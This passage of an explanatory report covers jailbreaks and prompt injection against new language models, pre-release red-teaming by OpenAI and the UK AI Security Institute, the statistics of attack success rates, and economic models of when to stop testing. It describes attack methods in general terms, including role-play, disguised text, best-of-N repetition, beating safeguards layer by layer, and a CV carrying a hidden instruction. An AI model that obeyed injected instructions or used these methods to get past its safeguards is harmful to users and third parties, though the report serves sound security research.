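# Security vulnerabilities in newly released language models and the trade-off between release speed and security testing

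## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and how a model is tested before release

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, then its flagship language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next). Within a day, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, meaning they had found prompts that made it do what its safeguards exist to prevent. OpenAI had tested the model before release, and a spokesperson put the effort at about 5,000 hours of red teaming (attacking one's own or a partner's system to find its flaws), according to SC World's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

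Holding a model back for another month of testing helps a good deal if such flaws result from haste, but perhaps very little if longer testing would have missed them too. The 5,000 hours of testing do not show which is the case. Fifty testers working forty-hour weeks would complete them in two and a half weeks, and five testers would need about half a year, but neither figure shows how many flaws remained. What testers can find depends first on how a model learns to refuse requests.

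### How a chat model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. During this stage, called pre-training, the model learns whatever helps with prediction, including dangerous knowledge, and it gains no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer then trains it on example answers written by people, and after that uses reward scores from a second model, which has learned to rate answers from people's comparisons of them. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse. It changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker can try to recover it.

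In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned both to follow users' instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can frame a request so that the model follows it instead of refusing. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model can understand requests worded in ways it never learned to refuse.

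The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that an application's developer places before the user's input. It is easy to write and change. But the model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any document it reads as one run of text, and NIST traces many of these applications' security weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems that check a model's requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of them for a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. A fast classifier first detects whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model assesses which kind of threat, if any, the answer might serve, and blocks high-risk answers. On Sol and Terra, another classifier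 monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer until a second check clears it. In OpenAI's test on deliberately hard cases, the full system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous biology material and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material. These cases are harder than ordinary traffic, but ordinary traffic is not representative of what a determined attacker sends.

A stricter setting would catch more but would also refuse more harmless requests (over-blocking). OpenAI concedes that its cyber safeguards get in the way of harmless users, and lets those users retry on a less capable model. Without the classifiers, Sol's trained refusals were less strict than those of the previous model, GPT-5.5. Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe ones, compared with 4.2%.

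The last layer is monitoring and access control. The developer looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, suspends some accounts, and reserves the most sensitive abilities for users it has vetted. These measures target users more than individual answers, and often take effect after the model has already given some of those answers. OpenAI calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool".

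How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose that safety training and the classifier each miss one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are independent, one request in a hundred gets past both, but if the same disguise fools both, the figure stays near one in ten. NIST warns that classifiers may fail in the same places as the models they guard. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make that less likely.

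OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who needs a new trick for each one will get poor results slowly. The company therefore worries less about a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour, than about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests.

### Who attacks whom

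In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a harmless example, a company has trained its model not to swear, and a user gets it to swear by asking for a scene with a foul-mouthed sailor. The user wants the result, and any harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in a model's input so that they override those of its developer or user. It is indirect when the instructions are in a web page, a file or the output of a tool that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The victim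 is the user, and the attacker is a third party who never had direct access to the system. David C puts the possible damage at whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the tools that the model controls. The risk is therefore greater when the model can send email than when it can only write a summary.

There is some dispute over how to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. A user who types instructions that override an application's system prompt is performing prompt injection, but the attack looks much like a jailbreak. NIST's earlier edition classed jailbreaking as prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, called a mistake (Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Willison (2024) counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application combines its developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text from someone else. Otherwise,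 it is an attempt to get round the model's own safety training. NIST's 2025 edition treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack", carried out by the main user, and separates indirect injection because a third party carries it out. NIST's division is more useful for testing, because a jailbreak tester sends forbidden requests and checks whether the model helps, while an injection tester gives the model an innocent task, plants something in the material it reads, and checks whether it departs from that task.

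### The main classes of attack

Role-play is the oldest and simplest class of jailbreak. The attacker gives the model a character or fictional setting in which the forbidden answer would be natural to write, so that the model's tendency to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Disguised text exploits a different weakness. The attacker writes the request in a code, an unusual spelling or a little-used language that the model can read but that its safety training barely covered.

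Gradual steering spreads a request over many messages, none of which needs to look dangerous on its own. A classifier that checks messages one at a time has little to detect, so developers have had to add systems that check whole conversations.

In automated search, a program or another model writes the attacks. Some methods use the internal parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download (its maker cannot recall or repair the copies). The strings of text these methods find often work on closed models too. Other methods don't need access to the target's parameters. One model proposes an attack, the target answers, a third model judges the answer, and the process repeats until an attack succeeds.

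Both manual and automated attacks can be static or adaptive. Static attacks come from a fixed list, while in adaptive attacks the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. The difference matters when interpreting test results, because a model may resist every attack on a published list if its developer trained it on that list or on similar attacks, and still fail against someone who spends an afternoon adjusting them.

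### From checkpoint to launch

GPT-5.6 is a convenient example because OpenAI published some dates for its release. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and outside testers often get these before the final version. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints of Sol and a further variant, all with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Testing without the filters shows what the model can do, but not how well the filters work.

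Developers test the safeguards separately, partly in-house. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Without safeguards, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and the figure fell to zero for that attack.

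Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June 2026. The system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards, is dated 9 July. The testing window (the time between testers' first access and release) was 36 days, counting to that date. OpenAI says it dealt with everything these four organisations found before launch.

In several further rounds of testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported jailbreaks and OpenAI fixed them. AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' outputs in real time, which real attackers can't, so an outsider would need longer, perhaps much longer. AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in the last round before OpenAI launched. OpenAI had worked on the specific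 jailbreaks that AISI reported, and AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

Testers cannot start on the safeguards until the model is nearly finished and the safeguards are in place, and they have only until the launch date. Each attack they find takes up some of that time, because the developer has to reproduce it, change something and hand the system back, so the last changes get the least testing.

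The version tested may also differ from the version released. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards throughout those five weeks in response to what testers found, so an attack that failed in the first week was tried on a different system from the one released. A fix can also introduce a new vulnerability, which only another test would reveal.

OpenAI keeps revising its models after launch, and it cautions that scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those originally published. On 3 August it added prompt-injection tests by GPT-Red, a newer automated attacker, to the GPT-5.6 card. It also keeps a rapid response team for reported jailbreaks, and outside testing continues. NIST recommends continuous testing of this kind because any evaluation measures a model at one moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could find.

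### Why a jailbreak is unlike a software bug

Programmers usually fix a security flaw by finding and correcting the faulty code, and this works well for SQL injection, the flaw that prompt injection is named after. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending queries in a form that keeps the user's text separate from the command, so the database cannot mistake one for the other. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model has no internal distinction between commands and data and only predicts what comes next from the text so far. Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to give less weight to instructions inside a document, or by marking the document off from the rest of the text. A list of banned phrases helps less, because attackers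 can reword an attack in endless ways.

Jailbreaks also don't come from a line of code that a developer can correct. Retraining the model or adding a classifier makes a group of related answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Whether an attack works also depends on chance, because chat models normally pick each token partly at random. The same request can fail many times and then succeed. A tester who tries an attack once and gets a refusal has therefore learned little, and a developer who cannot reproduce a reported jailbreak may not have tried enough times.

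Jailbreaks also have no settled severity score of the kind that security teams use to rank software bugs, and there is no agreed rule for what counts as a jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had used in a large comparison of jailbreak methods. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers such requests has not failed, but the comparison counted each answer as a successful attack.

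### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the numbers in this field are attack success rates, and the same test can yield two very different but correct rates. If a tester tries each of ten forbidden requests ten times, one request might get through on five tries, three others once each, and six never. The success rate is then 8% per attempt (8 of 100) and 40% per request (4 of 10).

The gap widens with the number of tries. If each try has a chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

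$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $k$ at 392, this comes to about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took 392 from a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, both on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The Huang method drew 392 answers to each request and selected the most promising one, while the rival method drew only one answer.

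Repeating a request many times can appear to work almost as well as a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on a small Llama 2 model, and the best one succeeded on 88% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to that model without a jailbreak, 50 times each and with the randomness set high, and 83% of them succeeded at least once, though the two studies used different judges.

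An average success rate per attempt can also hide how much repeated attempts help. In further runs on Llama 2, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest randomness settings, while the rate over 49 tries climbed as randomness rose. When randomness is low, a given request tends to either work every time or fail every time, so repeating it doesn't help. Raising the randomness gives many requests that had almost no chance of working a small chance, which is often enough for at least one of 49 tries to succeed.

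Finally, somebody has to decide whether each answer counts as a success, and with thousands of answers that is usually another model. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the tester reports will then be, on average,

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, with a judge that classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of the successes and miscounts 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks clearly less safe, but the whole difference comes from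 the judge's errors. Something similar has happened in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that their judges often mistook one safe habit of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful answer, an error they rarely saw with other models.

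## What theory says about testing time and release dates

A developer that could measure attack success rates without error would still have to decide when to stop testing. Software companies faced the same decision long before language models existed, and economists and engineers have modeled it in several ways. Some of these approaches apply to language models better than others.

### The best day to stop

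The standard model of software testing comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. A program starts with $N$ flaws. Testers are equally likely to find any of them, finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another, and programmers remove every flaw that testers find. If $m$ is the daily discovery rate for each flaw, the expected number left after $T$ days is

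$$N e^{-mT}.$$

With 20 flaws and $m$ at 0.05, testers find about one flaw on the first day. About ten remain after two weeks and five after four weeks. The number never reaches zero, so testing until no flaws are left isn't a usable rule.

A stopping date requires costs. Suppose each day of testing and delay costs the developer $k$, and each flaw left at release does harm $b$, in the same units. The total cost is then

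$$kT + bNe^{-mT}.$$

One more day of testing costs $k$ and saves about $bmNe^{-mT}$, the harm from the flaws that testers would find that day. The saving shrinks as flaws become scarce, and the developer should stop when it has fallen to $k$. Solving for $T$ gives the best testing time:

$$T^*=\frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{bmN}{k}.$$

If $k$ is larger than $bmN$, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves. The three cases below use made-up numbers. Each has 20 flaws and $m = 0.05$.

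| Case | $k$ | $b$ | Best testing time | Flaws left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 10 | 32 days | 4 |
| Competition makes delay more costly | 5 | 10 | 14 days | 10 |
| Cheap repair halves the harm | 2 | 5 | 18 days | 8 |

Competition raises $k$ because customers may go to a rival while they wait. When flaws are easier to repair, $b$ falls because each flaw does harm for a shorter time. In both cases the developer releases sooner and with more flaws, which is the best choice for the developer itself.

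The length of the testing window is weak evidence of how careful the developer was, because a short window can be best either when testing works very well or when it hardly works. If testers worked twice as fast ($m$ = 0.1) as in the starting case, the best testing time would fall from 32 days to 23, with two flaws left. If they worked at a fifth of the starting speed, it would fall to zero, because testing would find too little to justify the delay.

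The developer also counts only the harm it bears, while the harm from a jailbreak usually falls on others. A developer that bears half of a harm of 10 will test for 18 days, the same as if repair were cheap. But in this case the full harm still occurs, so society as a whole would be better off with 32 days of testing.

Several of the assumptions fail for language models. Attackers can keep rewording a jailbreak, so there is no fixed $N$ to count down from, and a fix may not remove the flaw completely.

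Some jailbreaks are also harder to find than others. Suppose that half of the 20 flaws have a daily discovery rate of 0.095 and half a rate of 0.005, which keeps the average at 0.05. After 32 days, about nine flaws remain instead of four, nearly all of them hard to find. The best testing time drops to about 19 days, with about eleven flaws left, because finding the hard ones takes so long that the delay outweighs the harm they would do. This conclusion depends on hard flaws being no more harmful than easy ones. If the hard ones are universal jailbreaks, each may do far more harm than a narrow one, and much longer testing could be worthwhile.

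### Patches and rivals

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. The company pays once to write a patch and can then send it to every customer at almost no extra cost, so in a larger market it has a reason to release early with more bugs and fix them later.

They conclude that a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it is available sooner and the firm spends more on patching, so customers can still be better off.

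The patching argument fits only some language models. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, one change reaches every user at once. *Patching the Cloud*, a research note on software that the vendor runs itself, points out that such a vendor also bears a larger share of the cost of defects. Hosting therefore lowers $b$ through quick repair but raises it through the developer's larger share of the harm, and the formula alone can't show which effect is larger. The maker of an open-weight model can't repair copies that users have already downloaded, so the patching argument doesn't support releasing it early. *Sell First, Fix Later* bases its case for early release on what customers gain, and that case is weaker when the victim of a jailbreak never used the product.

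*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI and flaws cannot be patched. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

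Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\delta$ raises its chance of winning by $\delta/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so the cut brings in $se\delta/\mu$. But the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs it $\delta/n$. No team has a reason to change course when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

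$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if that fraction exceeds 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both at 1, two teams choose $s=0.5$ and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. With two teams and the same values of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability. More teams usually add risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. At $e=0.5$ and $\mu=6$, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

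Unlike the competitors in this race, language-model developers release new models repeatedly and share the market, so a developer that releases a month late hasn't necessarily lost. A jailbreak on launch day is also rarely irreversible. But the incentive to test less still applies, because a developer that does so gets all of the advantage of being early and bears only some of the harm.

In both models, competition leads developers to release sooner. Arora and colleagues find that this can help customers, while Armstrong and colleagues find that it mostly adds danger. Which model fits better depends on whether a flaw can be fixed in time. A fix next week is good enough if a jailbroken language model swears at someone, but it may come too late if the language model gives real help with a biological weapon. In that case, Armstrong and colleagues' race model fits better.

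*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to delay the public release of an AI model that can find vulnerabilities in other people's software. The reason is unrelated to flaws in the model itself and would apply even if nobody could jailbreak it. Attackers need only a working exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Releasing the model to both sides at once preserves the attackers' advantage. Releasing it to defenders first gives them time to patch before attackers can use it, and the best head start balances this benefit against the drawbacks of delaying public release. In the paper's calculations, early access for defenders gives the better outcome, although the figures for each side's capabilities are estimates from a panel of language models.

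### The honeymoon effect

If Goel and Okumoto's curve described security flaws after release, outsiders would find flaws fastest in the first days, when the most remain. Clark, Frei and colleagues tested this in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) on 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. They recorded the publication dates of the first two exploitable vulnerabilities in each release.

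Clark and colleagues call the time between a release and its first vulnerability the honeymoon. In 62% of the releases, the honeymoon was longer than the time between the first and second vulnerabilities. This would have happened about half the time if vulnerabilities had turned up at a steady rate, and less often if the rate had been falling. The median honeymoon was 110 days, and the median ratio of the honeymoon to the wait for the second vulnerability was 1.54.

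They attribute the honeymoon effect to attackers' unfamiliarity with new software. Of the first vulnerabilities found in a release, 77% also affected earlier versions. These can't have been easy to find, since everyone had missed them in at least one previous release. Familiarity also shortened the honeymoon, as the ratio was almost twice as high for vulnerabilities that were new to a release as for inherited ones. Some versions shipped with a vulnerability that already had an exploit. Counting those lowered the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the honeymoon effect disappeared.

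Clark and colleagues also cast doubt on one apparent success of careful development, the stricter security process that Microsoft introduced before Windows Vista. In Vista's first year, people found 66 vulnerabilities in it and 119 in Windows XP, which Microsoft had built without that process. But XP had been out for six years by then, and people had found only 28 in its own first year. The count depends on the attackers as well as on the code, and more people may have been looking for vulnerabilities by the time of Vista.

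GPT-5 had no honeymoon, with at least three jailbreaks claimed within a day of release. Attackers' familiarity with earlier models would explain this fairly well. A new chat model takes ordinary language through much the same interface as the last one, so attackers can start with whatever worked before. The closest match in the software data is a release that ships with a known exploit. The comparison is imperfect because Clark and colleagues counted only vulnerabilities with a demonstrated practical exploit, and a claimed jailbreak can fall well short of that. Still, if familiarity determines when the first vulnerability is found, another month of general testing may barely delay that discovery, while a few days spent retrying old attacks might delay it more.

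### What a clean test proves

Suppose that testers attack a finished model for 1,000 hours and don't find a single jailbreak. If they would find jailbreaks at an average rate of $r$ per hour, at random and independent times, their chance of finding none in $H$ hours is $e^{-rH}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$r=\frac{\ln 20}{H}\approx\frac{3}{H}.$$

If testers find no vulnerabilities in 1,000 hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3 vulnerabilities found per 1,000 hours. At a higher rate, testers would find nothing in fewer than one in twenty such tests.

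If a million users each spend six minutes trying to break the model after release, they put in 100,000 hours in total. At the upper limit of 3 finds per 1,000 hours, they would make 300 finds. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but testers can't conclude that from the test. To lower the limit to one find per 100,000 hours, they would need 300,000 hours of testing without a find, or about 150 people working full time for a year.

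This calculation assumes that an hour of public attack is as skilled as an hour of testing. Professional testers are better than most users and can sometimes see what the classifiers are doing, so the public's rate per hour could be much lower. But the public includes people with ideas that no tester had, and once one of them publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without any skill. The limit also applies only to the system that the testers attacked, so if the developer changes the safeguards afterwards, strictly speaking the count of clean hours goes back to zero.

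Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use small tests to predict how models respond to far larger sets of queries. A typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. They estimated each query's probability of producing a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. This probability can be above zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses. They took the ten highest probabilities in a test, fitted a line to how quickly queries became rarer as the probability rose, and extended it to predict the highest probabilities in a far larger set.

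Jones and colleagues forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are rough, but they are more useful to a developer than knowing only that 900 queries produced no bad answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a simpler formula for the same problem. If a share $F$ of queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is $1-F^n$. If one query in 10,000 is that risky, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, while 100,000 user queries will almost certainly include one. The formula worked well on 7,725 test queries, of which 30% were used to estimate the risks and the rest to check the results. But the checking set was only a little over twice the size of the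 estimation set, so this test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used.

Both methods assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries. Adaptive attackers break that assumption by looking for kinds of queries that the test left out.

### The power law in repeated attempts

Attackers can succeed far more often by trying the same forbidden request many times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (December 2024) sent models 159 forbidden requests, each in up to 10,000 random variations. At least one variation produced a harmful answer for 89% of the requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. When Sonnet was asked only once, in plain words, it gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests.

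If $A$ is the share of requests that succeed within $x$ attempts, their results roughly followed a power law,

$$-\ln A = a x^{-c},$$

with constants $a$ and $c$ for each model. Sonnet's rate was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, which puts $c$ at about 0.28. Every tenfold increase in attempts then cuts $-\ln A$ roughly in half. Continuing the line to a million attempts would give about 93%, so an attacker gets less and less from each extra attempt but never hits a wall.

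Such a law could let a developer with little time predict the result of a large attack from a small test. Hughes and colleagues forecast their final success rates from the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. However, the forecasts were consistently too low when the final rate was high.

The power law depends partly on the list of requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from a single request with a fixed chance of success on each try. The chance that every try fails then falls exponentially as tries are added, much faster than a power law. The slower power-law decline appears only in the average over many requests, because a few with a tiny chance of success keep failing long after the others have succeeded. One small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, showed no overall power law. A developer that tests with a different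 list of requests may therefore get a different curve from the same model.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, denies that there is a clean power law at all. He fitted a statistical model to results from five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards). In his model, the exponent rises as attempts accumulate, so requests that have not yet succeeded do so faster than a fixed power law would predict. This is consistent with the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues got, and it means a developer relying on their method would underestimate the risk. Biroli could predict results at 10,000 attempts from data on at most 100. Most of his experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the request, which a user of a closed model can't do, but a check with altered text showed the same structure.

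Neither version of the curve covers attackers who learn from each refusal, and they may need far fewer attempts. A developer has plenty of time to notice someone sending 10,000 versions of one forbidden request through a monitored account.

### The argument that prompts can undo any alignment

If a prompt could always bring back behavior that training had suppressed, there would be a firm limit to what more testing could achieve. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that prompts can do something close to this. Alignment here means training or instructing a model to behave as its developers want.

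They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved. Before anyone enters a prompt, the bad source has a small weight $\alpha$ and the good one $1-\alpha$. A prompt shifts these weights in the way that evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses. If the prompt is text that the bad source would be much more likely to produce, then the model's continuation comes mostly from the bad source too. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by about $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how different the two sources are. Because the odds multiply, even a minute starting weight grows quickly. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

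$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

This result is discouraging because the formula depends on $\alpha$ only through its logarithm. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives prompts of one to seven sentences. If much longer safety training made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the attacker would need about three more sentences with $\beta$ at 5.

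Some common defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A protective system prompt adds an amount proportional to its own length. Drawing $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences, or about one sentence for 100 answers at $\beta=5$. In an experiment on the chat model Llama 2 13B, a few sentences from a deliberately misbehaving copy, about as many as the theory predicted, were enough to make the original misbehave. The misbehaviour was disagreeableness, which is far less serious than giving usable instructions for a weapon.

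The assumptions about the bad source are the easiest part of the proof to attack. The bad source has to stay bad after every possible prompt, and stay clearly different from the good one as the text gets longer. A tiny chance of a bad answer, which practically any model has, isn't enough. Wolf and colleagues show that a model can always be split into two sources, but they don't show that a real model can be split into two with these properties. They used specially trained copies as stand-ins in their experiments because nobody can extract the actual sources. They also score behaviour one sentence at a time, so a model counts as misaligned once its next sentence is bad, but an attacker who wants working instructions needs a long answer that is also correct.

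The proof also applies only to a model whose parameters stay fixed and which nothing steers while it writes. It doesn't cover a separate classifier that blocks the answer, or an account suspension. The formula limits how long the prompt has to be, but not how long an attacker has to search for it. Wolf and colleagues build their prompts by sampling from the bad source, which an attacker on a closed model can't do directly. Even if the theorem holds, a developer could still hope to make that search take weeks instead of minutes.

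## What expert testers find before launch

When expert testers measure how long it takes to find a working attack on a model before its release, they usually use the time to jailbreak, which is the working time they need to find a jailbreak of a specified kind. AISI has reported times from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

### How a team attacks an unreleased model

Before a launch, testers often get more access than customers do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the private red-teaming organisations a live view of the safeguards' decisions, through a special connection that otherwise behaved like the finished product. AISI had the same live view, as well as the exact wording of the policy behind those decisions.

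This feedback lets testers beat the safeguards one layer at a time. Suppose three independent layers each let through one in twenty variations of a forbidden request. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs a variation that passes all three, and only one in 8,000 does. A tester who can see which layer blocked the attempt can work on that layer until something passes, keep what worked and move on to the next, which takes about 60 tries on average. The attacker's thousands of tries would also give account monitoring far more to detect.

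Expert testers try old attacks first because doing so takes almost no effort. It also shows whether earlier fixes still work. Testers build up a stock of techniques that worked on earlier and weaker models, and OpenAI says that teams it has worked with over many launches don't start from scratch with each one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar work on OpenAI's next flagship model, for which the company retried known jailbreaks, varied them systematically, and ran automated searches for new kinds.

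Once an attack works on one request, the testers check whether it is universal. For GPT-5.6, the private red-teaming organisations had to use the same technique to get forbidden answers to several requests. OpenAI treated this as a first filter, then tried the attacks on longer tests such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

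A jailbreak is much harder to sustain over a long task. A CyberGym task can take hundreds of tool calls, and the safeguards can block any of them. If an attack passes each check independently with probability $q$, and a single block ends the task, the attack gets through $n$ calls with probability $q^n$. For 200 calls, that is about 13% when $q$ is 99% and about 82% when $q$ is 99.9%. A jailbreak that nearly always works in a short chat may therefore be of little use for a long intrusion.

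### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model answer a high share of forbidden requests about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes on the earlier model, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours to find, or about 40 times the effort by AISI's count. The two attacks worked about equally well.

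AISI links the improvement to extra safeguards at several companies, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to the companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken answers were generally nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The 40-fold comparison counts only whether the model complied, and a compliant answer can still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

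Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended categories. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. This is partly because a developer may train a monitoring model to look for only one kind of misuse. Biological weapons also overlap with fewer harmless topics than some other subjects do, so a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Protection can be uneven even within a category, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

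That gap would explain how a new model can look robust in its system card while people post toxic answers from it online soon after launch. The system card and the posts can both be accurate, because the developer tested the requests it had worked hardest to block and the public tried others.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies almost as much between developers as between categories of misuse. Davies's team took about 30 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on one company's recent model and about five hours on another's. Open-weight models were quick to break because anyone who has the parameters can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor.

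A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the success rates of attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may write in a language or code that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

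The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that how well safeguards work depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. This is plausible, but AISI publishes no measure of effort to compare with the attack times. Effort also isn't the same as time spent testing. A company may gain more from building a good classifier months before launch than from an extra two weeks of test attacks just before it.

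### Six hours for GPT-5.5, and every round for GPT-5.6

AISI's later tests of OpenAI models concerned cyberattacks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber requests, and AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that made the model produce forbidden content for all of them. The jailbreak took six hours to find, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

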